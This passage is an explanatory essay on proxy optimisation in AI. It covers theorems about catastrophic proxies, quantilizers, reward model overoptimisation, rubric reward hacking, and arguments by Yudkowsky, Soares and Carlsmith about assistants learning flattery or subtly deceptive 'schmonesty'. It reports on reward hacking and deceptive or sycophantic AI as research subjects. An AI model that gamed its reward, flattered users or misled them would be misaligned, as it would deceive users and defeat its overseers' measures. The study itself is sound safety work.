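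Theorem 4.2 gives a more encouraging result for cases where humans rate some states as perfect, with a value of 1, and f takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy can then pass exactly when β is at least (m + 1)/|X|, where m is the number of perfect states. The proxy has to underrate every perfect state, because an optimiser could otherwise choose one of them, and it also has to overrate the worst state. If 10,000 states of the 20-switch railway were perfect, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about 10,001 states, or nearly 1% of the total. People who would be fully satisfied with many different outcomes can therefore tolerate a much less accurate proxy.

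But this protection is limited. Suppose the humans gave 1 instead of 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight. The agent would then need two errors to be catastrophic, but with one error it could still rate the crash equal to the best state. A Boltzmann optimiser that started from equal chances would then crash the trains half the time. The theorem also assumes that g can never exceed 1. If the agent's scores had no upper limit, it could rate the crash at 2, and one error would again be enough for catastrophe, however many perfect states there were.

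### A thin spike

Most real quantities vary continuously, and small disagreements about them do not matter much. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider a world whose state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both value functions, f and g, are continuous and scaled to have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. They draw test states from some probability density and accept g if the probability that it differs from f by more than a tolerance α is less than β.

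Theorem 5.1 states that a catastrophic proxy can always pass this test, whatever f is and however small α and β are. The proof builds one in these steps:

1. Start with a copy of f and trim its extremes slightly, raising its lowest values and lowering its highest ones by no more than half of α. This leaves room at the top of the scale.
2. Find a state b that humans consider the worst possible, so that f(b) = 0.
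3. Around b, add a narrow cone that rises to exactly 1 at b. This is the spike.
4. Add a second narrow cone somewhere else that goes down to 0. It does no harm and is there only because the definition requires g to reach 0.
5. Make both cones so narrow that a test state falls inside one of them with a probability below β.

Outside the cones, g is within the tolerance, so it passes. But g reaches 1 only at b, and a powerful enough optimiser gets arbitrarily close to b. Since f is continuous, human value there is close to zero.

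Suppose the world is a line from 0 to 1, the researchers draw test states uniformly from it, and they allow g to be wrong by more than 0.01 on less than one state in a thousand. Each cone can then extend just under 0.00025 to either side of its tip. The agent's value function climbs from nearly 0 to 1 over that distance, a slope of about 4,000.

Adding the worst state to the test does not solve the problem. If b is the only worst state and the researchers always check it, g has to be roughly right about b, so it cannot be fully catastrophic. But the spike can be at a state very close to b that is almost as bad, so an η-catastrophic proxy still exists for every η above zero.

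### Whether training would produce such a proxy

Like the result on tradeoff proxies, these theorems prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked function as "not particularly natural" and expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies would be well aligned with human values. On a real railway, for example, the settings that cause collisions all put two trains on the same track. An agent that had learned this from a few thousand examples would be unlikely to make an exception for one setting out of a million.

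Calculating how likely a catastrophic proxy is requires a probability for each value function that training might produce. Machine learning models seem to be biased towards simple functions, so a natural candidate is a *simplicity prior*, which gives each function a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. In the 20-switch railway, a program for "f, except at this one state" needs about 20 more bits than a program for f just to identify the state. If the exception adds 30 bits in all, the flawed function is about a billion times less likely than the correct one.

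How reassuring this calculation is depends on the programming language, which determines the length of each program. Someone could design a language in which the flawed function is a one-letter command and the correct one takes many pages. Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of language, or strictly of the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, can make the probability of any given function as high or as low as one likes. We therefore can't use a simplicity prior to judge how likely the flawed function is until we know which language corresponds to a real training process. Such a prior also favours errors that are short to describe, such as a reversed sign, and these can be large.

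A limit on slope gives firmer protection, at least when the world has few dimensions. Suppose that neither f nor g can change by more than S per unit of distance. If g overrates some state by e, the error can shrink by at most 2S per unit of distance from that state, so g must also overrate every state within (e − α)/2S by more than α. On a line with evenly drawn test states, that stretch must cover less than β of the line, so e must be smaller than α + 2Sβ. With S = 2, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the spike with a slope of 4,000 is impossible and the worst error anywhere is below 0.014. By the 2ε rule, even an unlimited maximiser then loses less than 0.03.

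In 100 dimensions, the same limit on slope gives almost no protection. The largest ball that fits in a 100-dimensional unit cube has a radius of one half and takes up about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of the volume. A cone-shaped spike nearly that wide can rise from 0 to 1 with a slope of about 2, yet test states drawn uniformly from the cube would almost never land in it. The limit on slope rules out a spike only if the test includes enough states from every neighbourhood the agent could reach. Real data usually vary in far fewer ways than the number of dimensions suggests, which makes the test more reliable near the data, but not in regions without data that the agent might still reach.

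An isolated spike is also hard to find. An optimiser of unlimited power finds it by definition, but a real agent that improves its plans step by step cannot detect a narrow spike until it is already on the slope. If it tried the settings of the 20-switch railway at random, it would need about half a million attempts on average. Misleading images are easier to find, because a search can make small changes that each raise the classifier's score. This suggests that the more dangerous errors in practice are broad ones, which a search can reach by small improvements, but tests are also more likely to catch them.

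The theorems also describe only what happens as power grows without limit. Neth makes the same criticism of the earlier theorem about missing attributes, since predicting how soon the harm comes requires further assumptions about the search. Suppose the agent in the 20-switch railway values one crash at 1 when it is worth 0. It values all the other states correctly, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with every state equally likely first raises the average human value from 0.45 to 0.87 at a power of 50. The average then falls to 0.31 at a power of 100 and to almost zero at 150.

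Neth considers a cautious strategy for such cases called "chill optimization," which means pursuing the proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. Someone must notice the decline, and the system must let people switch it off. The strategy works better for public policy than for the railway, where a crash could be the first sign of trouble.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

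Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit optimisation pressure rather than rely only on tests before deployment. They mention *quantilizers* as a possible design. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do in its place, weighted by how likely the person is to do it. It ranks these actions by the proxy and draws one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser. For values in between, it chooses actions the person might take, but they score higher on the proxy, on average, than the person's own choices would.

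Each action in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and every other action becomes impossible. If the actions in a spike have total probability b in the base distribution, the chance of choosing one of them is therefore at most b/q. With b = 0.001 and q = 0.05, that chance is at most 2%, however high the spike's proxy score, whereas a maximiser would be certain to choose an action in the spike.

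The choice of q depends on how bad the spike is. In this invented example, 0.1% of the base distribution consists of disasters worth −20, which the proxy rates above everything else. All other actions have normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy ranks them correctly.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a disaster | Average value when there is no disaster | Average value overall |
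|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.76 | 1.54 |
| 5% | 2% | 2.07 | 1.63 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 3.37 | −8.3 |
| 0.1% | 100% | – | −20 |

The best setting here is about 5%, but designers who do not know how common or how bad the disasters are cannot calculate it. They can only decide how many times the base distribution's risk they are willing to accept. As MIRI explains, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution, and quantilizing gets the most proxy value of any strategy with that guarantee.

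### The limits of the guarantee

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If the base distribution at the four-state junction gives every setting the same probability, the crash has a probability of 25%. A 0.05-quantilizer would then choose only from the top 5%, which consists entirely of the crash. To be safe, it would need a base distribution in which crashes are very rare, such as the distribution of settings that experienced signallers choose.

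Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that there must also be a limit to how far the proxy underrates actions. It may overrate them by any amount, as long as it does not overrate the demonstrated ones much on average. But if it can underrate actions without limit, hidden benefits in the base distribution can mask hidden harms. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. If a system imitates them, the benefits and harms cancel out on average. But if the harmful actions score higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer will take only those and do 100 of hidden harm each time. Carey also proves that only plain imitation has any guarantee when neither overrating nor underrating is limited.

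A sequence of choices creates a further problem, which MIRI's summary also mentions. If a disaster requires five particular steps, and a person takes each of them 1% of the time, the person takes all five by chance once in ten billion attempts. A 0.05-quantilizer that chooses each step separately may take each one with a probability of up to 20%, and all five with a probability of up to 0.03%, which is about three million times as high. Quantilizing over whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of 20, but it requires a good base distribution over whole plans, which is much harder to obtain.

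Quantilizers also cannot achieve much that people could not. With q = 0.05, a quantilizer acts as a person would in the best of twenty attempts. If a task is so hard that a person would succeed once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and its guarantee then provides almost no protection against rare disasters. Conservative concepts have the same problem when people want a new medicine.

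An agent that aims only for "good enough" might still build a maximiser to do the work for it. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer will usually avoid this if building a maximiser is a bizarre action under the base distribution. It is less clear how to make a system that really behaves as a quantilizer, and a reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem.

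Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong proxies. In all three, a system trained to maximise the proxy scored well on it and badly on the real task. In the first, a car had to escape from a valley between two hills, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, and the robot fell on its face. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, which earned unlimited points but was not what the designer wanted.

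The quantilizers did better than the maximisers every time, but they did not reliably beat simple imitation of the human players. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed imitation, while on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Theory guaranteed good performance only in the pinball game, but the best results came from the robot. This may be partly because each quantilizer learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, and so only approximated the distribution that the theorems describe.

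### A reversed sign

A spike is hard to detect and may never occur, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an easily detected error that researchers at OpenAI encountered. They were training a language model to continue text in ways that people would rate highly. They trained a reward model on the ratings and adjusted the language model to raise the score the reward model gave it. As with image generators, a penalty held the language model close to its original version so that it would keep writing natural English.

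While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both reversed, training pushed the model towards low ratings while keeping its writing fluent. Ziegler and colleagues remark that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The human raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the text it had to continue.

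Here a near miss was worse than no attempt. The original model, without any training on human ratings, would have written ordinary text. A reward unrelated to human preferences would probably have produced nonsense. A system needs an accurate measure of what people dislike to reliably produce the worst text, and the successful parts of the project provided one. The reversed sign would have done less harm with a less accurate reward model.

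The penalty did not prevent this because it discourages unusual text but does not cap how often the model can write it. Suppose 0.1% of the original model's continuations were explicit. A model that always wrote explicit text would receive a fixed penalty proportional to ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and a large enough gain in score would outweigh it. A 0.05-quantilizer with the same reversed score would have written explicit text at most 2% of the time.

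Any comparison between the reversed reward and human ratings would have exposed the mistake, since the two differ on nearly everything. Nobody made one in time because the researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. Raters were judging new text from the model throughout the run but had no way to halt it, so the researchers suggest giving them something like the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

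## Reward models pushed past their training data

A reward model with the right sign can still make text worse if training pushes too hard for high scores. Reward models are the most carefully measured of the learned proxies for human judgement, because researchers can repeat the experiment at little expense, measure the optimisation pressure, and check at each stage whether the text has improved.

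### From comparisons to a score

To train a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, the score, and adjust the whole network so that preferred responses tend to score higher. Under the usual *Bradley–Terry* formula, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are their scores. A one-point lead for A gives a probability of 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, a score of zero has no special meaning.

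Developers use these scores in two main ways. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they change the language model to make it more likely to write high-scoring responses. In both cases, researchers call the language model the *policy*.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports how people judged summaries from policies optimised to different degrees against a reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences, so people tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores.

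### A gold model in place of people

Tracing the whole rise and fall takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true value. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded the gold scores.

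Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its start by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average, over the texts the tuned policy writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each text has become. If 0.1% of a model's original output was explicit and the tuned model writes only explicit text, the KL is 6.9 *nats*. For best-of-n, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. They plotted their results against the square root of the KL, written d, because KL behaves like the square of a distance.

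They set the average gold reward of the original policy to zero. The gold reward R of the optimised policy then followed two simple curves:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d(a − b·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, a sets the early gains and b sets how quickly they turn into losses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

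The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, so gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). It returns to its starting value at d = a/b, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b times that distance. It returns to its starting value at d = e^(a/b), about 2.72 times the peak distance.

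Because each curve has only two constants, its shape relative to its own peak is always the same:

| Distance d, as a multiple of the distance at the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 94% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |
| 3 | −300% | −30% |

Neither curve drops suddenly after its peak. Developers who go a quarter past the peak lose only a few per cent of the gain, but the loss accelerates if they continue.

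With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1. The KL there is 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. At n = 60,000, about two thirds of the peak gain remains. The gain disappears at d = 4, or 16 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 24 million responses.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gold reward's slower rise, compared with the proxy score, to regressional Goodhart, and its later fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They mention seeing this in other experiments with the same setup, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

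### How much a better proxy helps

With larger proxies, the policy could be optimised further before its gold reward began to fall, and that reward peaked higher. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed as the proxy grew, while b fell smoothly, so the early gains were similar and the losses came later. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it began with better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

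More data also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with more recent models to see how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected among up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold reward rose very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm itself fitted almost as well. The trend held even when noise made a third of the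 labels wrong.

They also prove a limit that makes sense of this. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in step with ln M, because with less pressure they miss possible gains and with more they risk over-optimising.

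The limit does not explain why gold reward falls. In the proof, the proxy gives each response its average true reward given all the information in the comparisons. With such a proxy, extra pressure may be useless but does no harm on average, because the expected true reward always equals the expected proxy reward. Real proxies must therefore overrate the responses that a strong search finds.

### Light and heavy tails

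The outcome depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang found for Goodhart's law in general. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For *light-tailed* errors, such as normally distributed ones, this probability falls much faster.

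The penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point is usually proportional to the KL divergence between the two. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from error in the proxy and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the original.

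Suppose a policy usually behaves as before but, with probability 10/t, writes a text whose error exceeds t. Its average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, whatever t is. If the original probability of such texts was 1/t³, a heavy tail, the KL is about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. In the second case, the policy gets a much higher average reward with almost no KL penalty by writing an extreme text only once in 100,000 attempts. If the original probability was e^−t, a light tail, the KL stays near 10 nats however large t is.

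If error and true value are instead light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues get similar results for an agent that accepts any action scoring above a threshold.

They do not claim that training would find the bad policies in the heavy-tailed case, because that depends on how training proceeds. Developers could also rule those policies out by capping the reward. But a cap causes problems when true value is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are. A stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

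To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. In most cases the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. If a policy produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. This is evidence of light tails, but the search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

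The fall in gold reward is puzzling if real errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because errors are not independent of true value. To see how this could happen, suppose half of all responses are good and worth 1, and half are bad and worth 0. The reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones, perhaps because it was trained on fewer bad responses of each kind. Selecting responses that score above 1 helps, because 62% of them are good. Of those above 2, half are good, which is no better than choosing at random. Of those above 4, which are the top 1.2%, fewer than 6% are good, even though both error distributions are light-tailed.

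Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this. When the errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on true value, best-of-n converges, as n grows, to the level of true value with the widest spread of errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n with a very large n is worse than picking at random.

### Checking the top of the scale

Tests of reward models usually measure average accuracy, which is a poor guide to their accuracy on the responses that best-of-n selects. With 64 candidates, the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. Gui and colleagues therefore rank responses by score and plot the average true value at each rank. They prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if this curve falls somewhere as the score rises. If the reward model is wrong only about the top-scoring fraction δ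 of responses, the error has little effect until n is around 1/δ.

Gui and colleagues looked for such faults in 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. The responses had checkable answers, so they could compare scores with actual correctness without a gold model. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was correct more often than average. The six exceptions all involved a set of Python programming problems. One of those six reward models helped when there were two candidates but did harm as the number grew, losing 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others did harm even with two candidates, including a 7-billion-parameter Starling model that lost 16.5 points.

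These failures could be predicted from ordinary ranking accuracy almost as well as from the special check on the top scores. In the six bad cases, limiting the number of candidates, n, to a value chosen on half of the prompts improved correctness on the other half by about 9 points compared with always using 32.

How a reward model receives its input also matters. When four reward models received both the question and the answer, none showed a clear decline in correctness on mathematics with up to 256 answers per problem. When Gui and colleagues gave one of them only the answer, correctness peaked at 4 answers per problem instead of 64, then fell by 6 points by 256. The missing question was apparently not the whole cause, because the clear decline went away when they masked the question but kept the usual chat format. The reward model may have worked badly with an unfamiliar format.

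### Penalties, ensembles and retraining

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the popular KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from it. Developers could have got the same result by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the details of training.

An *ensemble* consists of several reward models trained on the same task. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes how developers can average the models' scores, use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the scores disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that using the lowest score prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. If three models each overrate 1% of bad responses and their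 mistakes are independent, all three overrate only one bad response in a million, but if they make the same mistakes, all three overrate 1% of them.

Real ensembles fall somewhere between these extremes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts two earlier results. Coste and colleagues found that combining scores cautiously can greatly reduce over-optimisation, especially when labels are noisy. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to error, partly because its members all came from the same language model.

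Caution can also make results worse. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) points out that pessimistic scoring can discard outstanding responses when the scores are informative, and argues that the right degree of caution depends on how the scores are distributed. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data later exploited their reward model more when training continued on fresh responses. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge responses by how often they would win a comparison instead of by their average reward. They prove that a modified version of best-of-n is not vulnerable under this standard, though the plain version still is.

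Another approach is to replace the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers covered the distance d in k equal steps, trained a new reward model before each step, and found the same constants every time, the final gold reward would be b·d·ln k higher than after a single run over the same distance. If a single run went far enough to lose its whole gain, covering that distance in two steps would instead give about 1.9 times the best gain a single run can reach. The calculation must fail for very large k, since otherwise the gain would have no limit. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives some experimental support for the approach. Its method, which retrains the reward model during optimisation and corrects for the change in the policy's responses, reached a higher gold score than any setting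 of the KL penalty did.

### Rewards from checklists

Developers also train policies with *rubrics*, written checklists that another language model applies to each response. A rubric makes the proxy easier to inspect, but a policy can still raise its score while doing worse at the real task, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

Many rubrics score a response by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a rubric for advice about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 1 point each for five matters of style. A polished answer that never mentions an ambulance scores 5 out of 10, the same as a blunt answer that only says to call one. The rubric lists the right criteria, but adding their points makes them interchangeable,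 just as a plain sum of pleasure, novelty and knowledge lets more pleasure make up for the loss of the other two. Developers can reduce the problem by grouping criteria so that a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

The language model that applies the rubric makes mistakes too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that model's score as the sum of true quality, noise, and a bias towards features such as length and flattery. Averaging repeated judgements would reduce the noise but not the bias, which a policy learns to exploit.

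A better judge does not solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used strong language models to compare responses from before and after training. The judges preferred the later responses when they applied the rubric, but preferred the earlier ones when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric had rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors.

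*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that when policies are trained on rubric rewards, their performance on unfamiliar tasks rises and then falls, as it does with learned reward models. It proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy has no fixed target to exploit. This helps when a policy relies on a few faulty criteria, but it can't supply criteria that were never in the rubric.

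### Gradual on average, over a limited range

Within the range that these experiments cover, the decline is gradual on average. For best-of-n, the range is easy to state:

| Experiment | What stood for true value | Largest n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A reward model with 6 billion parameters | 60,000 | 10.0 |
| Aouad and colleagues | A reward model with 70 billion parameters | 8,192 | 8.0 |
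| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | Checked answers | 256 | 4.5 |
| Gui and colleagues, five kinds of task | Checked answers | 32 | 2.5 |

Picking the best of 60,000 responses, which gives a KL of about ten nats, is a lot of selection, but those responses are only a small part of what a policy could write. If the original policy would write a certain disastrous response once in a billion attempts, the 60,000 responses have only a 0.006% chance of containing it. Reinforcement learning could still teach the policy to write only that response, at a KL of 20.7 nats. Reinforcement learning generally moves policies further than best-of-n does, but Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods by KL, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL for the same improvement.

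A smooth curve within the tested range does not guarantee safety beyond it. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with heavy-tailed errors, true value had clearly declined by n = 512 when the tails were heaviest. With milder heavy tails, it was still rising at that point, even though theory implies that it must eventually fall back to the average. Gao and colleagues add that their curves may no longer hold if policies become able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, though they did not expect this of the models they tested.

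Averages can also hide sudden changes. Gao and colleagues show the responses that one small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it selected a response about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and from 3,000, one about a hole drilled in rock, which scored 0.27. The gold score jumped each time a new response got the highest proxy score. An average over many prompts looks smooth because these jumps come at different sample sizes, so it doesn't show that value falls gradually from one selected response to the next.

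The best of 30,000 responses described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this 0.55, higher than the sponge response. The gold model is also a proxy, so a response that both models overrate counts as a success. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because people's labels can differ from what they really want and the experiment cannot measure the resulting loss. The fall in gold reward therefore need not match the fall in what people care about. On the Python problems, where Gui and colleagues could check correctness directly, three reward models made the results worse from the second candidate onwards.

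## An AI assistant with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty

A reward model only scores text, but the assistant that developers train with it acts on the ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty it learned in training. Those ideas may not quite match the human ones.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, asks how dangerous such a mismatch would be. He imagines two AI systems that both behave honestly throughout training and testing. One is motivated by the human concept of honesty and the other by "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty on every case in training but differs from it in some others. The second system isn't pretending. Carlsmith does not say where the two concepts differ, but schmonesty might permit deliberately misleading someone with true statements if no such case came up in training. An AI could similarly learn a concept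 of helpfulness that means "whatever makes the user say that I helped".

### Friendly behaviour with other causes

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI assistant with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty to kill everyone once it is powerful enough. They make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page of the book's online supplement, *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, outlines the two main steps: an AI system's preferences will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, and those small differences will be enough for it to prefer a world without people.

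Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the measured behaviour. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the result to a squirrel hoarding nuts. The squirrel just wants to hoard nuts, with no plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, because evolution could produce that instinct long before it could produce a squirrel that understood winter. They suspect that chatbots acquired a drive to flatter people in a similar way. A system with a drive to help would praise users only when praise did them good, while one with a drive to flatter keeps praising them even when they are close to psychosis.

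Training might still go wrong even if it produced no such instincts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" fit the training data equally well, and they think current systems are learning the second. Developers could separate the two with examples of advice that users liked and later regretted, but this would work only for harms that somebody noticed.

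A system may also have many motives at once. On another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or the owner's approving looks, and probably some mixture of these. They see an assistant's friendliness as the current balance of many such drives, which shifts when the system's intelligence or the situations it meets change. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases them as saying that training a mind tells you little about what it will want outside the conditions of training.

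Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Sweetness used to be a good guide to nutrition, but people now make unhealthy foods that taste better than anything their ancestors ate. Evolution also selected people for passing on their genes, but few try to donate sperm or eggs. In an informal online poll, they asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children around the world to each carry one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of having tens of thousands of children. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

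The second step requires only one troublesome preference. They argue that a system with a huge mixture of preferences is likely to have at least one that is open-ended. The system could always satisfy that preference a little more by using more matter and energy, and people would die as a side effect.

This differs somewhat from the earlier argument in *Value is Fragile*. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book doesn't rely heavily on the old thesis because current technology is too poor to produce "that kind of close miss", such as a machine that has learned love, happiness and novelty but left out music. He expects a machine that gets some parts of human values roughly right on the training data but gives its highest ratings to outcomes far from anything its makers hoped for. On this view, the error is small only where there were training examples. How much value is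 lost through a slight error then matters less, because a powerful system will end up with a much larger one.

### What a model understands and what it wants

Evolution could not have made early humans want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. But as Carlsmith points out, language models learn what people mean by "helpful" and "honest" from human writing, so they already have these concepts when developers start to train them as assistants.

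Matthew Barnett (2023) had already argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make people at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Soares, somewhat less worried. They had often described a *value identification problem*, the problem of specifying a function that can distinguish valuable outcomes from worthless ones. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a building, and it throws her out because the wish specified her distance from the building but not her health. In a 2017 talk, Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which an enchanted broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

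GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, seldom made mistakes like these. It usually did what people meant, and when they asked it which outcomes were good, it answered nearly as sensibly as an average person. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to use a model's answers as a value function about as good as human judgement. He does not claim that MIRI expected AI systems to lack an understanding of human values, or that GPT-4 cares about those values. In his reading, MIRI thought that specifying the function and making a machine pursue it would both be hard, and specifying it is turning out to be easier than MIRI expected.

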